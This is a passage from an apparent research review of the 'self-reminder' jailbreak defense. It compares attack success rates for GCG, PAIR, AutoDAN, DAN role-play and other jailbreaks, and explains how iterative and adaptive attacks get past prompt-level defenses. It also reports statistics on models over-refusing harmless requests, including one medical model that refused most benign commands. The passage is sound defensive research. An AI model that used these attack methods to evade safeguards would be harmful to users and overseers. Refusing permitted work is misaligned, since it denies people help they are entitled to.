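| DAN role-play prompts | 42.8% | 40.0% | 38.2% | 42.1% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| DSN | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, transferred | 7.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, white-box | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
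| Random search | 83.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 60.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% | 48.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| **Average attack success** | 23.7% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 20.1% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Refusals, AlpacaEval | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 1.6% |

The CodeAttack row gives the paper's overall rates, which are lower than the simple averages of its five equally large categories. With no defense, for example, the overall rate is 15.2% and the category average is 24.2%. The defenses rank in the same order either way.

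Of the three prompt defenses, goal prioritization had the lowest average attack success, as in Zhang and colleagues' original tests, but it was also the only one that refused any OR-Bench requests. In-context defense did much worse than either reminder, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues had found. The optimized reminder did better than the handwritten one on average and refused fewer ordinary requests, so a paper that tests only the handwritten version may understate how well reminders can work.

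The reminder's effect varied widely by attack, which the averages obscure. More than half of its improvement came from the random-search attack. Against DAN prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules, the handwritten version lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. It had done far better on ChatGPT in Xie and colleagues' main experiment, against persona jailbreaks from the website Jailbreak Chat. Prompts from that site never worked on the newer Qwen2.5-72B, even with no defense, so they could no longer be used to distinguish a good defense from a bad one.

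These results come from a single model. Yin and colleagues also ran DoubtProbe on Llama-3.1-70B, but not the other defenses.

### What does it mean to beat two sentences?

The self-reminder is a useful baseline because it is so easy to use. A new defense that needs training, extra model calls or access to the model's internals should do clearly better than a short instruction that anyone can paste in. DiffuGuard, which changes how a model generates text, let through more of Hazimeh and colleagues' attacks than the reminder did on every model tested. It would be hard to recommend for those attacks without some other advantage.

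Winning a comparison of attack success rates is less informative, partly because a defense can get a low rate by refusing almost everything. In Yin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt, had the lowest average attack success rate, 0.4%, but refused about 96% of harmless requests. Kim and colleagues had found that nearly half of attacks got past SmoothLLM on Starling and Zephyr, so the results may partly reflect how each team implemented it.

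The comparison also depends on the attacks used. Yin and colleagues used fixed prompts for the main comparison, including some that PAIR had generated in advance. When they let three attack methods adapt to DoubtProbe's responses, success rates were 4%, 10% and 22%, compared with an average of 3.3% in the main tests. They didn't run these adaptive attacks on the reminder. It might have done much worse, but the size of DoubtProbe's lead under these conditions is unknown.

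A developer could also use a new defense alongside the reminder. DoubtProbe and ReFuse block some requests, while the reminder changes how the model answers the rest. The Dream results suggest that a combination might work well, since ReFuse and the reminder had such different weaknesses, but it could also refuse more harmless requests. For a developer who already uses a reminder, the most useful test would compare the reminder alone with the reminder plus the new defense.

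## Do reminders fail under adaptive attack and make models refuse harmless requests?

Most of the attacks in the comparisons so far did not change in response to the defense, but a real attacker can try something else when an attempt fails. Xie and colleagues tested only two adaptive attacks, both handwritten, and the reminder held up fairly well. Automated attacks have since done much better against it. The evidence on whether the reminder makes models refuse harmless requests is more mixed, with a small effect on most models and a very large effect on at least one.

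### White-box attacks

Wei and colleagues tested the reminder against two white-box attacks, which can use a model's internal values as well as its answers. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a request, and AutoDAN searches for readable text. These are the attack success rates after 100 steps of searching:

| Model | Attack | No defense | Self-reminder | Two example refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
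| Vicuna | GCG | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| Llama-2 | GCG | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen | GCG | 63% | 44% | 24% |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN | 91% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama-2 | AutoDAN | 54% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen | AutoDAN | 55% | 53% | 23% |

The reminder made almost no difference against AutoDAN. Wei and colleagues conclude that it is less effective against white-box attacks than against black-box attacks, but for GCG this depends on whether one compares the reduction in attack success or the rate that remains. The reminder lowered GCG's success rate on these three models by an average of about 10 percentage points, both in white-box attacks and when the suffixes had been optimized on other models. But the white-box attacks started from a much higher rate, so their average success rate with the reminder was 55%, compared with 28% for the suffixes optimized on other models.

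The reminder gave little protection against these attacks, even though they may not have been adapted to it. Wei and colleagues kept their example refusals in the prompt during the search, which made the test of in-context defense fully adaptive, but they don't say whether they did the same with the reminder. If they optimized the attacks on an undefended model and added the reminder afterward, an attacker who knew about it could probably do better than these figures suggest. If the reminder was in the prompt during the search, the figures are a fair test of the version they used, which was only in the system message.

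### Attackers with many attempts

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, used a version much closer to the original, putting the reminder's text on both sides of the user's message and changing only "ChatGPT" to "assistant". They were testing their own method, Intent-FT, which trains a model to write down the intention behind a request before answering it.

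They ran three main attacks on 100 harmful requests. DeepInception puts every request into the same fictional story. PAIR keeps rewriting the request, and Adaptive Attack combines a handwritten template with an automated search. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. None of the models gave an answer that scored 10 when asked directly.

| Model | Attack | No defense | Self-reminder | In-context defense | Intent-FT |
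|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepInception | 49% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 48% | 91% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive Attack | 90% | 82% | 91% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DeepInception | 63% | 11% | 68% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 97% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive Attack | 99% | 96% | 98% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
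| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 74% | 94% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive Attack | 63% | 36% | 12% | 0% |

The reminder was very effective against the fixed story, cutting that attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 86% to zero. It was much less effective against the two attacks that keep searching, especially on Qwen.

Part of the reason is that these attacks get many tries. PAIR ran 15 attacks in parallel for up to three rounds, giving it up to 45 tries at each request, and only one had to succeed. Adaptive Attack could take up to 1,000 search steps. Yeo and colleagues report that most existing defenses failed against PAIR in the first round.

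A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10% and n = 45, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 99%. If a reminder halves p to 5%, the chance is still about 90%. The same reminder would look excellent in an experiment that counted every attempt separately, as Xie and colleagues' did, and almost useless in one that measured whether the attacker ever succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, and PAIR uses its failed attempts to improve later ones, which should help the attacker further.

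Yeo and colleagues also tested two classifiers that screen for harmful content, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard 3. On Llama, PAIR still succeeded more than half the time against them, compared with 48% against the reminder and 19% against Intent-FT.

Reminders have also done badly against a newer attack on diffusion language models. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* that the attack's success rate stayed at 69.5% to 72.0% with the reminder on one set of harmful requests and rose on another.

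### The Purple Problem

A defense can fail because it has a poor definition of harm, or because it can't enforce a good one. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, isolated the second kind of failure by choosing a rule with no gray areas: an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who tested self-refinement.)

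They didn't test the self-reminder, but they tested a version of in-context defense. They took three models they had already trained to avoid the word and added four examples of the model declining to answer a question about purple things. All three then avoided the word on every ordinary test question.

The researchers then added suffixes they had optimized without the examples in the prompt. Two of the models almost always said "purple", avoiding it 0% and 1.8% of the time, while the third, based on Vicuna, avoided it 100% of the time. When the researchers repeated the search with the examples in place, the Vicuna-based model avoided the word 6.7% of the time. Testing only the first set of suffixes would have made the defense look perfect on that model, so it matters how Wei and colleagues optimized the attacks they used on the reminder.

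The exact rates probably don't carry over to reminders, since developers put far more effort into training models to refuse help with crimes than to avoid a color. The attacker could also see everything about the system, including the model's weights. But the general argument still seems to apply. A prompt-level defense changes the model's input but doesn't check its output, so an attacker can look for any input that still produces the forbidden output.

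Defenses did make the attacker work harder. On one Llama-based model, the attacker's search took 100 steps before any safety training, about 500 after the first round of training, and 2,300 after further training against attacks. The paper doesn't report how much the in-context examples contributed to this increase, if at all.

### Harmful requests without a jailbreak

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested the reminder on models controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave 72 models 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or push a patient out of bed. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

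They then added the reminder to the 17 models that had violated these principles more than 80% of the time. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The rate fell on 15 of the 17 models, so the reminder probably had a real effect, but the largest drop was only 13 percentage points. With the reminder, the best of these models still violated the principles 71.9% of the time.

We can learn little about jailbreaks from this, because the commands were direct and the researchers chose models that mostly obeyed them without any trick. They also put the reminder's opening passage before the robot's long system prompt, so the reminder's request to answer "the following user query" was far from the actual query. This may have made the reminder less effective.

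Nakao and Takemoto argue that the effect was small because reminders depend on safety training the model already has. Xie and colleagues gave the same explanation for their poor result on Vicuna. It is plausible, but Nakao and Takemoto's experiment doesn't test it because they didn't try the reminder on any of the safer models.

### Does a reminder improve a model's judgment?

A defense can reduce harmful answers by making the model better at recognizing harmful requests or by making it more likely to refuse any request. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, call the first "harmfulness discrimination" and the second a "safety shift".

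To tell them apart, they asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse a request, and read off the probability it gave to each option. They asked twice with the option labels swapped, in case the model favored one label, and took the average. They then calculated the effect of each defense separately for harmful and harmless requests:

mean shift = average refusal probability with the defense − average refusal probability without it

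Suppose a defense raises the refusal probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for harmful requests and from 0.1 to 0.3 for harmless ones. The mean shift is 0.2 for both. This is a pure safety shift, in which the model becomes more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If only the refusal probability for harmful requests had risen, the gap would have widened and the defense would have improved discrimination. The researchers also measured the distance between the two distributions of refusal probabilities, because averages may not reflect changes in their shape.

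They found that reminders mainly produce a safety shift. Methods that rework the request, for example by having the model first describe the user's intention, were better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Most experiments used models that accept images as well as text, but a text-only Llama model showed the same pattern.

The results are milder when measured by the answers the models actually wrote. Long and colleagues tested two sizes of the LLaVA model on two sets of requests. The reminder raised refusals of harmful requests by 6 to 18 percentage points, and refusals of harmless ones by only 1 to 4. On the larger model and the harder set, for example, refusals of harmful requests rose from 30% to 47%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 8%.

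These results may be compatible. If harmful requests are already closer than harmless ones to the point where the model refuses, the same increase in caution will make it refuse a larger share of them. Making the model more cautious can therefore be worthwhile when harmless requests are far from that point, but may do more harm than good when they look suspicious.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated them as a measure of the model's real preferences, and across defenses the probabilities correlated only moderately with how often the models refused harmful requests (0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). The reminder also differed from Xie and colleagues' text. It was a longer prompt that told the model to inspect the image for signs of danger and to answer "I am sorry" if it found any.

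### How often do reminders cause over-refusal?

Xie and colleagues' innocuous language tasks couldn't show whether reminders make models refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues later also used GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and argued partly from the results that in-context defense avoids the false alarms of other methods. GPT-4's GLUE score rose slightly with two example refusals, from 88.1 to 89.4, but this isn't evidence about false alarms.

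XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous, is a more suitable test of whether the reminder makes models refuse harmless requests. Hazimeh and colleagues got mixed results on it with diffusion models. Yeo and colleagues report that Llama with the reminder refused the harmless questions at a high rate, and say the reminder sometimes makes a model overly cautious.

Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful commands as a similar but helpful one, and counted how often the models refused these. With the reminder, nine of the 17 models refused more often, seven refused less often, and one showed no change. The overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.569). But one medical model, medgemma-4b-it, went from refusing 7.0% of the harmless commands to 96.3%, which made it useless as a robot controller.

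The p-value doesn't show how important medgemma-4b-it is. The test ranks the changes by size, so that model's jump of 89 percentage points counts only as the largest of 17. In a simple average, it would add more than five points by itself, about as much as the reminder took off the average violation rate. A developer using medgemma-4b-it would also face the whole jump, whatever happened with the other 16 models.

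The commands and the scoring may also have made over-refusal look rarer than it would be elsewhere. The harmless commands were meant to promote patients' welfare, so they looked less suspicious than XSTest questions do. Only explicit refusals counted, not answers with unnecessary warnings or partial help, so the rate would mostly miss vaguer answers like those Xie and colleagues saw on borderline questions.

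### What can be said for reminders?

One reply to these criticisms is that a reminder requires few resources and usually does little harm to ordinary performance. On three reasoning tests, Yeo and colleagues found that it usually changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. In the one large exception, GPT-4.1-mini's score on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 61.8% to 27.7%, close to random guessing. In-context defense caused a similar drop, to 34.4%, although neither defense had much effect on the model's other two scores. The paper doesn't explain this. The model may have refused questions about chemistry or biology, or the added text may have changed how it reasoned or presented its answers. Developers should test a reminder on the intended task before relying on it.

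Another reply is that a reminder can be combined with other defenses. Long and colleagues tested several combinations, and the table shows the results for two of them on an easier and a harder case. "Safety training" means further training on examples of safe answers, and "stating the intention" means having the model describe what the user wants before it answers.

| Defense | Smaller model, MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered | Larger model, MOSSBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered |
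|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 30% | 96% |
| Reminder | 12% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 49% | 88% |
| Reminder and safety training | 56% | 93% | 74% | 62% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 26% | 97% |
| Reminder and stating the intention | 36% | 97% | 49% | 90% |

On the smaller model, combining the reminder with safety training stopped far more harmful requests than either did alone, with little downside. But on MOSSBench, whose harmless requests are designed to look suspicious, the same combination made the larger model refuse more than a third of them. Combining the reminder with a stated intention made models refuse fewer harmless requests, but on MOSSBench it did hardly better than the reminder alone.

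A reminder could also work alongside a filter that checks finished answers, the approach Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan favor. They suggest that defenses applied earlier could reduce the number of answers the filter has to reject. But filters also make mistakes, and one common harm classifier they used as a filter rejected 64.3% of a model's answers on an ordinary reading comprehension test.

Finally, defenders can argue that reminders should be judged on models with good safety training. Xie and colleagues' results support this, since the reminder worked much better on GPT-4 than on Vicuna. Yeo and colleagues' results partly support it too, since the reminder barely helped Qwen against PAIR, and they consider Qwen the model with weaker safety training. But in Wei and colleagues' white-box tests, the reminder reduced GCG's success least on Llama-2, the model that resisted GCG best without a defense.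 None of these studies tested the reminder on a leading chatbot from late 2026, where safety training is presumably strongest.
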